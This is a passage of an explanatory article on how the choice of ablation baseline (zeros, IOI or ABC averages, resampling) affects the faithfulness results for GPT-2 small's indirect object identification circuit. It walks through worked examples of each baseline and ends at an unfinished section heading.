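# Ablation baselines in the analysis of GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

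## What is the IOI circuit, and what does it mean to ablate part of a model?

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit and argued that it is mainly responsible for the model completing unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts.

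To test their claim, Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside the circuit and measured how well the rest of the model still did the task. Switching off part of a model is usually called ablation, though Wang and colleagues mostly write "knockout". Ablating a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement is easy to overlook.

The circuit is still a common reference case. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied language model circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, include IOI among six tasks on which they compare circuits in models of two to four billion parameters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published list of heads as a test case because other people had already compiled it.

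### The task

An IOI sentence opens with a clause that introduces two people. A second clause repeats the name of one, the subject, who gives or says something to the other, the indirect object. The model sees the sentence through the final "to" and has to predict the indirect object's name. The discussion below refers to four positions in the sentence: IO (the indirect object, "Mary" in the example), S1 and S2 (the first and second mentions of the subject, "John"), and END (the final "to", where the model makes its prediction).

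Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every inserted word is a single token, the unit of text that the model reads, so sentences from one template line up position by position. Each template comes in two name orders. The example about Mary and John has the order ABBA, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order BABA. If the two orders are equally common, always picking the first name, or always the second, fails on half the sentences. The resulting collection of sentences is the IOI distribution, written p_IOI in the original paper.

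GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 sentences, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. However, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports a run over all 9 million sentences that can be made from the BABA templates and the original word lists, in which the model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

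### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Researchers label a head by its layer and number within that layer, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The layers communicate through the residual stream. At each token position, the model keeps a vector that starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP reads this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. It also shows that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own term to that sum. It therefore makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution and to ask what happens when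 that term changes.

A head moves information between positions. Its attention pattern assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, and the head copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at END into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities.

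### Three steps and seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit carries out a short algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They sort the 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, S1+1 is the token right after the subject's first mention.

| Class | Heads | Position | Function |
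|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and record that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about the subject's name one token to the right |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to S1+1 and detect the repetition by this second route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and steer the Name Mover Heads away from the subject |
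| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and copy that name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to names and lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

In the example, the chain begins at the second "John", where heads in the early layers write information to the residual stream that the name is a repeat. The S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to END, where it enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads. A head's query helps determine which tokens it attends to. Without the information about John, the Name Mover Heads would spread their attention over both names. With it, they attend more to Mary, and on average they give the IO token 0.59 of their attention. They then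 raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal (the identity of the repeated name) and the position signal (where that name first appears). The position signal has the larger effect.

Some of the classes are less clearly defined than others. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like Name Mover Heads. The others vary, and one attends mainly to S1 and copies the wrong name. The Negative Name Mover Heads work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls head 10.7 a "copy-suppression head", a later label from McDougall and colleagues. The abstract on the ICLR conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the circuit 28 heads, but the paper's own text and appendix give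 it 26.

If the algorithm is about right, the model should make more mistakes when a sentence also repeats the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then gave the subject's name a higher probability than the indirect object's 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

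### The circuit's output and the figure of 87%

One can draw a model as a computational graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit C is a part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues compute the circuit's output on a sentence x, written C(x), by running the whole model M on x with every node outside C ablated and reading the logits.

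In "every node outside C", a node is an attention head at a particular token position. A Name Mover Head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at END, so its output is ablated at every other position. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. The MLPs, token encodings and normalisation steps between layers all stay in place, so C(x) is the output of the 26 heads together with these components. Ablating the first MLP alone reversed the model's preference between the two names, and so did ablating all the MLPs except the first. The circuit is therefore best read as a claim about which attention heads matter when the MLPs run normally.

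The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one:

$$f(C(x);x) = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

A difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same probability, and a negative difference means that it gives the wrong name a higher one. Since logits are logarithms of relative probabilities, a difference of d makes the correct name e^d times as likely as the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calculates odds of about 35 to 1 from an average difference of 3.55.

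Wang and colleagues write F(C) for a circuit's average logit difference over the IOI distribution. For the full model, F(M) is 3.56. They measure faithfulness by the gap between the two averages, |F(M) − F(C)|, which for their circuit is 0.46, or 13% of F(M). Their main result, that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance, comes from this gap. It implies that the circuit's average is about 3.10, which corresponds to odds of roughly 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model.

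Miller and colleagues express this as the percentage of the logit difference recovered, 100 × F(C)/F(M). The percentage can exceed 100, when the ablated model favours the correct name more strongly than the intact model does, and it can fall below zero. Because it is calculated from averages, sentences on which the circuit overshoots can offset others on which it falls short.

One table in the original paper seems hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 87%. It lists the circuit's logit difference before and after removing individual heads. The first row, where only the head under test has been removed, appears to put the intact circuit at 2.62, which would be 74% of the full model's value. Wang and colleagues report 87% as their result, and later work uses that figure for comparison.

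### Something always takes the head's place

Let h(x) be the output of a head on the sentence x. To ablate the head is to run the model on x with some other value a in place of h(x). There are three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets a to a vector of zeros.
- **Mean ablation** sets a to the average of h over a stated set of sentences.
- **Resample ablation** sets a to h(x′), the head's output on one other sentence x′.

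The result of a single resample depends on which sentence was drawn, so experimenters usually repeat it with many sentences and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions. The two results can differ because the network is non-linear.

It is tempting to think of zero ablation as plain removal and of the others as substitutes for it. The residual stream gives no support to this. Later components read a sum of many terms, and during training the head always contributed one of them. Suppose that its output consists of a fixed part m, the same for every sentence in some set, and a part v(x) that varies from sentence to sentence and averages out to nothing:

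$$h(x) = m + v(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both m and v(x). Mean ablation over that set removes v(x) and leaves m. Resample ablation also leaves m, but replaces v(x) with v(x′), the varying part from the other sentence. If later components depend on m to function normally, zero ablation will cause damage unrelated to the information the head carried about x. Wang and colleagues suspected that later nodes might rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning.

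The alternatives also have problems. An average of many activations may not resemble anything the head produces on a real sentence, an objection that the Redwood Research write-up *Causal scrubbing* raises against mean ablation. A resampled activation is realistic, but it carries information about a different sentence. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information about x that later components needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert information, so that the model treats x as a different sentence or receives a combination of activations that never arose in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing.

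The measured effect of ablating the four S-Inhibition Heads depends heavily on what replaces their outputs. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with the heads' outputs on altered versions of the sentence. When the altered sentence had random new names in the original arrangement, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the same repeated name but swapped the positions of IO and S1, the difference fell to −0.99. When the indirect object and the subject swapped roles, it fell to −3.16, meaning that the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

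Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of ablation baseline. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. But they were asking whether the circuits for different tasks overlap, which is a coarser question than what percentage of a logit difference 26 heads recover.

The replacement value is also only one of several things an experimenter has to settle. Miller and colleagues count six:

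- the size of the parts (layers, heads, single neurons);
- whether the replacement reaches all later components (node ablation) or only one chosen receiver (edge ablation);
- the value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

The IOI test used heads, node ablation, averages and specific positions, and it destroyed information outside the circuit during a normal run.

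The remaining choice is which sentences to average over. The ablation baseline consists of the replacement value and the sentences it comes from. Wang and colleagues averaged over the ABC distribution (p_ABC), which fills the same templates with three different names. In an example from Miller and colleagues, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", no name occurs twice and neither Gary nor Nora is the obvious completion.

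## Why did the authors average over sentences with three different names?

Wang and colleagues rejected two simpler replacements, zeros and the average over the IOI sentences, in favor of the ABC average. They argued that zeros disturb the model in ways unrelated to the task, and that the IOI average leaves task information in place.

### The case against zeros

Wang and colleagues call zero ablation the naïve approach. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and they suspect that later components rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias term.

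A bias in a neural network is a constant that a component adds regardless of the input. The fixed part of a head's output can act as a bias, even though nobody designed it to.

The faithfulness test makes the problem worse because it ablates nearly everything at once. At END, for instance, the circuit keeps only 17 of the model's 144 heads. Setting the other 127 to zero would remove whatever constants they normally contribute, and many small losses could add up to a large one. The model also rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so if a large constant part is missing, the remaining parts make up more of the rescaled vector than usual.

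Some evidence suggests that the constants are large. The post *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, whose author had experimented with GPT-2 models, describes the average activation of the residual stream as quite large at every layer of transformer models. This evidence is indirect because the stream also contains the token encodings and the MLPs' outputs, so its average could be large without every head's average being large.

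Wang and colleagues' direct evidence against zero ablation is that it gave noisy results, but they give no figures for the noise and no zero-ablation result to compare with the 87%. A reader therefore cannot tell how large the noise was or whether it would have changed the list of heads. Their case against zeros rests mostly on how the model is built. Miller and colleagues share the concern and extend it to Gaussian noise, where the experimenter adds random numbers to the token encodings. They warn that either replacement can push the model far from its normal activations.

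### An idea from work on modular addition

The remedy is to replace the head's output with its average output. Wang and colleagues describe this as similar to a bias correction in Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). Grokking is the sudden switch of some small models from memorising training examples to solving new ones, long after they have fitted the training data.

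Nanda and Lieberum studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They found that it represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, and they wrote its activations as sums of such waves plus a constant term. To test how much the model relied on a frequency, they removed the matching waves from its output and measured how much worse the predictions became. They left everything else unchanged, including the constant term, so the result reflected the loss of the waves rather than a bias.

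*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a later replication, makes the same separation. To see which waves the neurons respond to, Balcells subtracts each neuron's average over all inputs, "to remove the effect of the bias term". Mean ablation does the reverse, keeping the average and removing the rest.

Nobody can run a model on every English sentence, so anyone who mean-ablates a head in GPT-2 small has to choose a reference set of sentences to average over, and the choice affects the result. Addition modulo 113 doesn't require this choice, because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and a computer can run all of them.

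### What an average keeps and what it deletes

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference sentences and keeps information that is constant. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. If the names in the reference sentences are random, the head's average output no longer identifies any particular name, but it still contains the information that the head is outputting a name, because that was true in every sentence.

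An invented example shows why the reference set matters. Suppose a head's output at S2 is a single number (real outputs are vectors). The head writes 3 whenever a name is at that position, and adds 1 if the name has occurred before. Suppose also that a later component has adapted to the usual value of 3, so it subtracts 3 from its input and treats the remainder as the signal for a repeated name. On any IOI sentence, the head writes 4 and the later component gets a signal of 1.

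| Replacement | Value | "A name stands here" | "The name is repeated" | Signal to the later component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | present | present | 1 |
| Zeros | 0 | deleted | deleted | −3 |
| IOI average | 4 | kept | kept | 1 |
| ABC average | 3 | kept | deleted | 0 |

Zero ablation removes both pieces of information. It also gives the later component a signal of −3, although the signal is always 0 or 1 on ordinary sentences of this form. If the model then fails, the experimenter cannot tell whether the cause is the missing information about the repetition or the abnormal value.

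Replacing the head's output with its average over IOI sentences changes nothing. Every IOI sentence repeats a name at S2, so the head writes 4 on all of them, and the average is also 4. The experimenter would see no drop in performance and might conclude that the head plays no part in the task, even though it carries the information the task requires.

The ABC average is 3. No ABC sentence repeats a name, so the extra 1 is gone, but there is still a name at that position, so the 3 remains. The later component gets the same signal it would get from an ordinary sentence without a repeated name.

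### Why the IOI average leaves too much in place

Wang and colleagues give the same reason in one sentence, saying that an average over the IOI distribution would not remove enough of the information that helps with the task, such as the fact that a name is duplicated. They do not report the circuit's score with IOI averages, but other experiments in their paper suggest how much difference these averages would make.

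Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads with outputs from other IOI sentences, in which a different name was repeated at the same positions. The resulting drop in logit difference was less than 8% of the drop from intervening on the S-Inhibition Heads, which come later in the circuit. When they instead used outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop was at least 88% of the S-Inhibition drop.

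These heads' outputs therefore matter mostly because they carry the position of the first mention, which is the same in every IOI sentence with the same template and name order. An average over such sentences would preserve that position and make the heads look almost irrelevant, as in the invented example. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues removed all three Duplicate Token Heads from the circuit by replacing their outputs with ABC averages, the circuit's logit difference fell to 0.60.

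The comparison is not exact, because the first two results come from single sentences, not averages. Much would also depend on whether the experimenter averaged each name order separately. If an average mixed ABBA and BABA sentences, the repeated name would appear first in some sentences and second in others, so the position signal would partly cancel. The average would still carry the information that a name was repeated. Combined with the name itself, which the model can read from the token at S2, that information might be enough to mark John as the name to avoid.

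In the faithfulness test, this leftover information would inflate the circuit's score. The experimenter ablates the heads outside the circuit, but the heads inside it can still use any information in the replacement activations. Suppose someone proposed a circuit without any Duplicate Token Heads or Induction Heads. If the replacements were averages over IOI sentences, they would still carry constant information that a name is repeated and where it first appeared, so the incomplete circuit could still get a high score.

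### What the ABC distribution changes

Averaging over ABC sentences removes information about which names, place and object a sentence mentions, because these vary. The average also can't contain the information that a name is repeated, because no ABC sentence repeats one. It does keep the positions of the names, verbs and commas, and the fact that the prompt ends where a recipient should follow, because all sentences from a template share these.

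Averaging over ABC sentences also removes information about name order. In an IOI sentence, it matters whether the subject, which is the repeated name, comes first or second in the opening clause. In an ABC sentence, neither of the first two names is repeated, so swapping them produces another ABC sentence that is just as likely. The same averages therefore work for both the ABBA and BABA versions of a template.

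The ABC average is neutral about repetition only if the model treats a new name as the default case, a condition that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The third name in an ABC sentence is always new, so the average keeps that information. This made no difference in the invented example, because the head added nothing for a new name. But suppose that the head added 1 for a repeated name and subtracted 1 for a new one. The ABC average would then be 2 instead of 3, and the later component would receive a signal of −1, which falsely indicates that "John" at S2 is a new name. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing.

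### Why each template and each position needs its own average

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over ABC sentences separately for each template and token position, although a single average per head would have been simpler. They did this to preserve grammatical information unrelated to the task, since the same position can play a different grammatical role in different templates.

Two of their templates illustrate the problem:

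- Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to
- The [PLACE] [B] and [A] went to had a [OBJECT]. [B] gave it to

Both templates have fifteen tokens, counting punctuation marks. The eleventh token is the subject's second mention in the first template and the full stop before that mention in the second. An average over both templates would mix a head's output on names with its output on full stops, and would match neither. It would also blur the information that this position holds a name, which an average within a single template preserves because it is the same in every reference sentence.

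In symbols, for a head h, a token position i and a template T, the replacement value is

$$\bar{h}_{i,T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x' \in \text{ABC}_T} h_i(x')$$

where ABC_T is the set of ABC sentences made from T, N is their number (around seven per template, according to Miller and colleagues), and h_i(x′) is the head's output at position i on the sentence x′.

Averaging by position only works if position i has the same role in every sentence of the set, so every inserted word has to be a single token. If one name took up two tokens and the others one, every later word in that sentence would shift by one position, and the average at S2 would include outputs from the word before it.

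The drawback is that the ablated model is defined only for sentences from these templates. To run the circuit on a new sentence about two people and a gift, the experimenter would first have to write a template for it, fill it with random names and compute new averages.

### The faithfulness test, step by step

With the averages in hand, the test that produced the 87% runs as follows.

1. For each template, generate ABC sentences by filling the name slots with three random names.
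2. Run the intact model on these sentences, record the output of every head at every position, and compute the averages.
3. Take an IOI sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Identify its template and find the positions S1+1, S2 and END.
4. Run the model on this sentence from the first layer to the last. Whenever a head outside the circuit produces an output, overwrite it with the average for that head, position and template. Do the same to the heads in the circuit, except at the one position where each of them belongs.
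5. Read the logits at END and subtract the logit of "John" from that of "Mary".
6. Repeat this for many IOI sentences and average the results.

The circuit's resulting average is about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the intact model. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later noted that resampling is more destructive than mean ablation in this case.

The example sentence has fourteen tokens, so it has 144 × 14 = 2,016 combinations of a head and a position. Averages replace 1,990 of them. The other 26 make up the circuit, with two heads at S1+1, seven at S2 and seventeen at END. The circuit's share is 1.3% in this example but 1.1% over the whole dataset, because most of the templates are longer.

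The model computes the outputs of these 26 heads during the altered run, from a residual stream that already contains the averages, instead of using outputs stored in advance. The two Duplicate Token Heads in the first layer are an exception because they read the token encodings directly, so ablation cannot affect their input. All the later heads in the circuit read the altered stream, so an error in an early head can carry through to the logits. The test therefore covers how the heads work together as well as their separate contributions.

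The test never ablates the MLPs, the layer norms or the token encodings. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only attention heads move information between positions, which the IOI task requires.

The circuit includes no heads at the IO position, so in the ablated model all 144 heads there contribute only averages, which contain nothing specific to Mary. The name is still present at that position in its token encoding and in what the MLPs compute from it, and a Name Mover Head at END has to copy it from there. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that this is possible. They took the residual stream at the position of a name just after the first MLP and calculated what each Name Mover Head would write if it attended only to that position. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an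 average head.

The same reasoning sets the bottom of the scale. In an empty circuit, averages replace the output of every head at every position. The token at END is always "to", and no information about the names can reach it, so the logits are the same for every sentence made from a given template. Because both names are drawn at random from one list, the indirect object has no advantage over the subject on average, and the expected logit difference is zero. Heads outside the circuit output the same averages whichever names the sentence contains, so any preference beyond chance in the ablated model must have passed through the seventeen circuit heads at END.

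IOI averages would also give an empty circuit a score of zero, so the two reference sets produce the same scores at the endpoints of the scale. They produce different scores in between, for circuits that include the Name Mover Heads but lack some of the heads that detect the repeated name.

### What the choice assumes

Every ABC prompt breaks off where a name would fit. If a head at END helps the model recognise that a name should come next, its average output over these prompts still does so, and the 26 heads in the circuit get that help even when the head itself is ablated. Wang and colleagues thus assume that the IOI task is to choose between names once it is clear that a name should come next, and that deciding to output a name at all is not part of it. Miller and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They say that a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for outputting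 a name should use zeros, and one who takes that context as given should use means.

The logit difference builds in the same assumption. If a head raises the logits of all names by the same amount c, the two increases cancel:

$$(\text{logit}(\text{IO}) + c) - (\text{logit}(\text{S}) + c) = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

A circuit could therefore recover the whole logit difference and still give most of its probability to words that aren't names. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name, which would show this failure. But they defined faithfulness by the logit difference, so the 87% reflects how much higher the circuit's logit is for Mary than for John, not how likely the circuit is to produce either name.

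This assumption comes more from the choice of reference sentences than from averaging itself. An experimenter could also average a head's output over ordinary web text. That average would keep any constant the head supplies everywhere, which answers the objection about biases. But most words in web text are not names, so the information that a position holds a name would vary across the reference set and largely average out. If one token in fifty were a name, and no names were repeated, the invented head from the table would have an average output of 3/50 = 0.06, so replacing its output with the web-text average would have almost the same effect as replacing it with zero.

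## What would replacement from a single sentence have done instead?

Wang and colleagues used activations from single ABC sentences to find the circuit, but they used averages for knockouts, including the test that gave 87%. Their search used path patching, a technique they introduced to measure a head's direct effect on another part of the model, excluding effects that pass through other heads.

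Path patching starts from an IOI sentence and an ABC sentence from the same template. The experimenter runs the model on both and stores the activations. In a third run, on the IOI sentence, the experimenter replaces the chosen head's output with its output on the ABC sentence, holds all other heads at their stored IOI outputs, and records what the receiving component computes from the altered input. In a last run, the experimenter inserts that result and recomputes the later layers. If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the drop over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

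"Interpretability in the Wild" replaces knocked-out activations with averages. It could have taken these replacements from single sentences too, but it doesn't compare the two methods or explain why it prefers averages.

When the authors presented the work online, they wrote that they had wanted to remove a node's effect without destroying the model's internals. They mostly discussed the reference sentences. In an early version of the project, they had averaged over IOI sentences, which was a problem because ablating the Induction Heads and Duplicate Token Heads then had little effect. They also wrote that they had come to see causal scrubbing, a method built on resampling, as a more robust way to validate circuits.

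Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the IOI paper, used single sentences in later work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer to replace activations with those from another data point. They cite the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually produce, and they note that more projects already use this method.

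### When the two methods agree

Let y stand for the outputs of all the ablated heads on a random reference sentence, and let f(x, y) be the logit difference when the model runs on the IOI sentence x with y inserted. Mean ablation computes f(x, ȳ), where ȳ is the average of y. Resample ablation, averaged over many draws, gives the expected value of f(x, y). If everything downstream of the ablated heads were linear, we could write

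$$f(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)\cdot y$$

and both methods would give a(x) + b(x)·ȳ. Resampling would only add variance, because each draw of y would push the result up or down.

For a model that is not linear, a second-order approximation of the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)] - f(x,\bar{y}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(H\,\Sigma)$$

where Σ is the covariance of y and H is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to y. The gap grows with the variation in the ablated outputs and with the curvature of the model's response. It can have either sign, so nothing in the mathematics guarantees that resampling will give a circuit a lower score.

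The two methods are also the ends of a continuum. An average over N independent sentences has 1/N of the variance of a single draw, so it is a resample when N is one and approaches the true mean as N grows. Miller and colleagues give a figure of around seven ABC sentences per template, so the averages in the faithfulness test would still have about a seventh of the variance of single sentences. Li and Janson encountered the extreme case with prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reaches the last token position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

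### Where they come apart

GPT-2 small has several kinds of non-linear steps. Suppose an ablated head sends a signal v, which is +1 on half the reference sentences and −1 on the other half, and a later neuron outputs max(0, v). The neurons in GPT-2's MLPs use a smoothed version of this function. Under resampling, the neuron outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Under mean ablation, the neuron always outputs 0 because the average signal is 0.

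In the intact model, this neuron also averages 0.5 over the reference sentences, and later components may rely on that average. Mean ablation preserves the head's average output but not the average output of the neuron that reads it. Wang and colleagues' objection that zero ablation removes biases therefore also applies to their own method, one step downstream of the head.

Layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, can also make the two methods give different results. Suppose that the circuit writes a signal of length 3 at END, and that the ablated heads write a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, pointing one way on half the reference sentences and the opposite way on the rest. With a resampled vector, the total has length 5, and dividing by that length leaves a signal of 3/5 = 0.6. With the average, the two directions cancel, so the total has length 3 and the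 signal is 1, even though the circuit's heads write the same vector in both cases. This effect would favor the circuit under mean ablation, but Wang and colleagues did not measure its size in GPT-2 small.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, so the effect of ablating two heads also depends on whether their outputs vary together. If one head contributes ±1 to a query and another contributes ±1 to a key, always with the same sign, the product is 1 on every real sentence. Replacing both with their averages gives 0 × 0 = 0. Resampling both from the same sentence gives 1. Resampling them from different sentences gives +1 or −1 at random, which averages to 0.

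The choice of metric can also make mean ablation and resampling give different results, even in a linear model. Suppose that two source sentences lead to logit differences of 0 and 6, and that their average activation leads to 3. Both methods then give a mean logit difference of 3. But under mean ablation the correct name gets 95% of the probability that the model assigns to the two names, while under resampling it gets 50% and 99.8%, or about 75% on average. A researcher who reported probabilities would conclude that resampling did more damage.

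### A definite wrong name or a blend

The methods also insert different information. On the ABC sentence "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", a head that copies names might write "Gary". Resample ablation would then insert "Gary" into the model's processing of the sentence about Mary and John. An average over many ABC sentences inserts a weak signal for each of many names, along with the part of the head's output that is the same for every name.

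The logit difference compares only Mary with John, so a boost to Gary's logit does not change it directly. The wrong name can still distort it indirectly by changing the output of a later head. The effect of an inserted activation on the answer depends on its source. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) took replacement outputs from unrelated text in the pre-training data, and for most heads the new direct effect on the correct token was close to zero.

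IOI sentences are much more disruptive sources. In the experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads, random names in the original arrangement left a logit difference of 2.45, which fell to −1.96 when Wang and colleagues also swapped the first two positions. Resampling these heads from IOI sentences with both arrangements equally common would give an average of about 0.25, with the individual results in two groups far from that average. A single ABC sentence should be less misleading, since it has no repeated name whose position the heads could encode.

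Wang and colleagues found that they could approximate all six results of this kind with a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

Each S is 1 when the inserted signal matches the original and −1 when it is inverted. The token signal can also be 0, for a random name. The mean error was 7% of the original logit difference, which looks like the linear case, where averages and single sentences agree. However, the position signal took only two values, and a straight line fits any two points, so the experiment doesn't show what an equal mix of the two would do.

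*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests intermediate doses by swapping the outputs of Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts by a fraction k, with 300 pairs at each dose. If the two prompts carry opposite signals, +1 and −1, a swap of size k leaves a signal of λ = 1 − 2k. At k = ½ the signals cancel, as in an average of the two prompts. At k = 1 the head carries the full opposite signal, as in a resample from the partner prompt. Complete replacement from an opposed sentence is therefore twice the dose of an average.

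### The case for resampling

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives several objections to replacing activations with zeros or averages. The best known is that this takes the model off distribution, into states it never reaches on real inputs. For example, if a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, and training has not constrained what later layers do with such a value.

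The effect on performance can therefore be arbitrary. The appendix gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when a module irrelevant to the data under study is set to its mean. If the model's predictions on these data are usually too high, mean ablation makes the module look useful. If they are usually too low, mean ablation appears to improve the model. Using random activations from real inputs avoids both errors.

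The remaining objection concerns variation that the model needs. Suppose a model normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but was trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, and so learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is zero. If M2's mean is zero, zero and mean ablation both trigger the fallback, and M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 does not trigger the fallback, so the model keeps using M2 and gets worse answers. The authors call this example somewhat unrealistic, but it resembles the Backup Name Mover Heads, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attributed to dropout.

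An intervention can reproduce the expected behavior accurately and still push activations off-distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three popular interventions, including patching along the difference between two means. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. None of the three interventions was plain resampling or the mean ablation used for IOI, so the result supports the general concern but is only weak evidence for choosing between those two methods.

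### Contradictions within one run

A resampled activation is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the rest of the run. In the faithfulness test on the sentence about Mary and John, resampling would replace 1,990 head outputs while the token encodings still contained Mary and John. The residual stream at Mary's position could then hold both Mary's encoding and information about Gary from earlier heads. A Name Mover Head would read a combination there that no real sentence produces. An average would add a vaguer mixture, which may affect the head less.

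Resampling also moves activations further from their original values, on average, than mean ablation does. If the original and replacement sentences come from the same set, the average squared distance is exactly twice as large. This may matter because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations.

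Supporters of resampling can answer that contradictions are part of the test. If the heads outside the circuit do not matter, information about Gary in their outputs should do no harm. That answer is fair if the hypothesis is that the rest of the model can carry any information. It is less convincing if the hypothesis is only that those heads do not help to choose between Mary and John, because a head that does not help with a task can still disrupt it by carrying the wrong name.

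*Causal scrubbing* partly concedes the point. It aims to keep the inputs to the altered model "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, but admits uncertainty about which correlations matter. It considers taking all the unimportant activations from one sentence, using a separate sentence for each group that feeds the same component, and using a separate sentence for every activation. It treats each as a reasonable test of a slightly different hypothesis and uses the grouped version by default. An IOI experimenter who resamples has to make the same choice, which doesn't arise with averages.

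*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes mean ablation as often preferable in controlled cases such as IOI, where a well-matched reference set preserves what all the prompts share. In the paper's own experiments on reasoning benchmarks, which lack such a reference set, mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

### Is the average only a cheap approximation?

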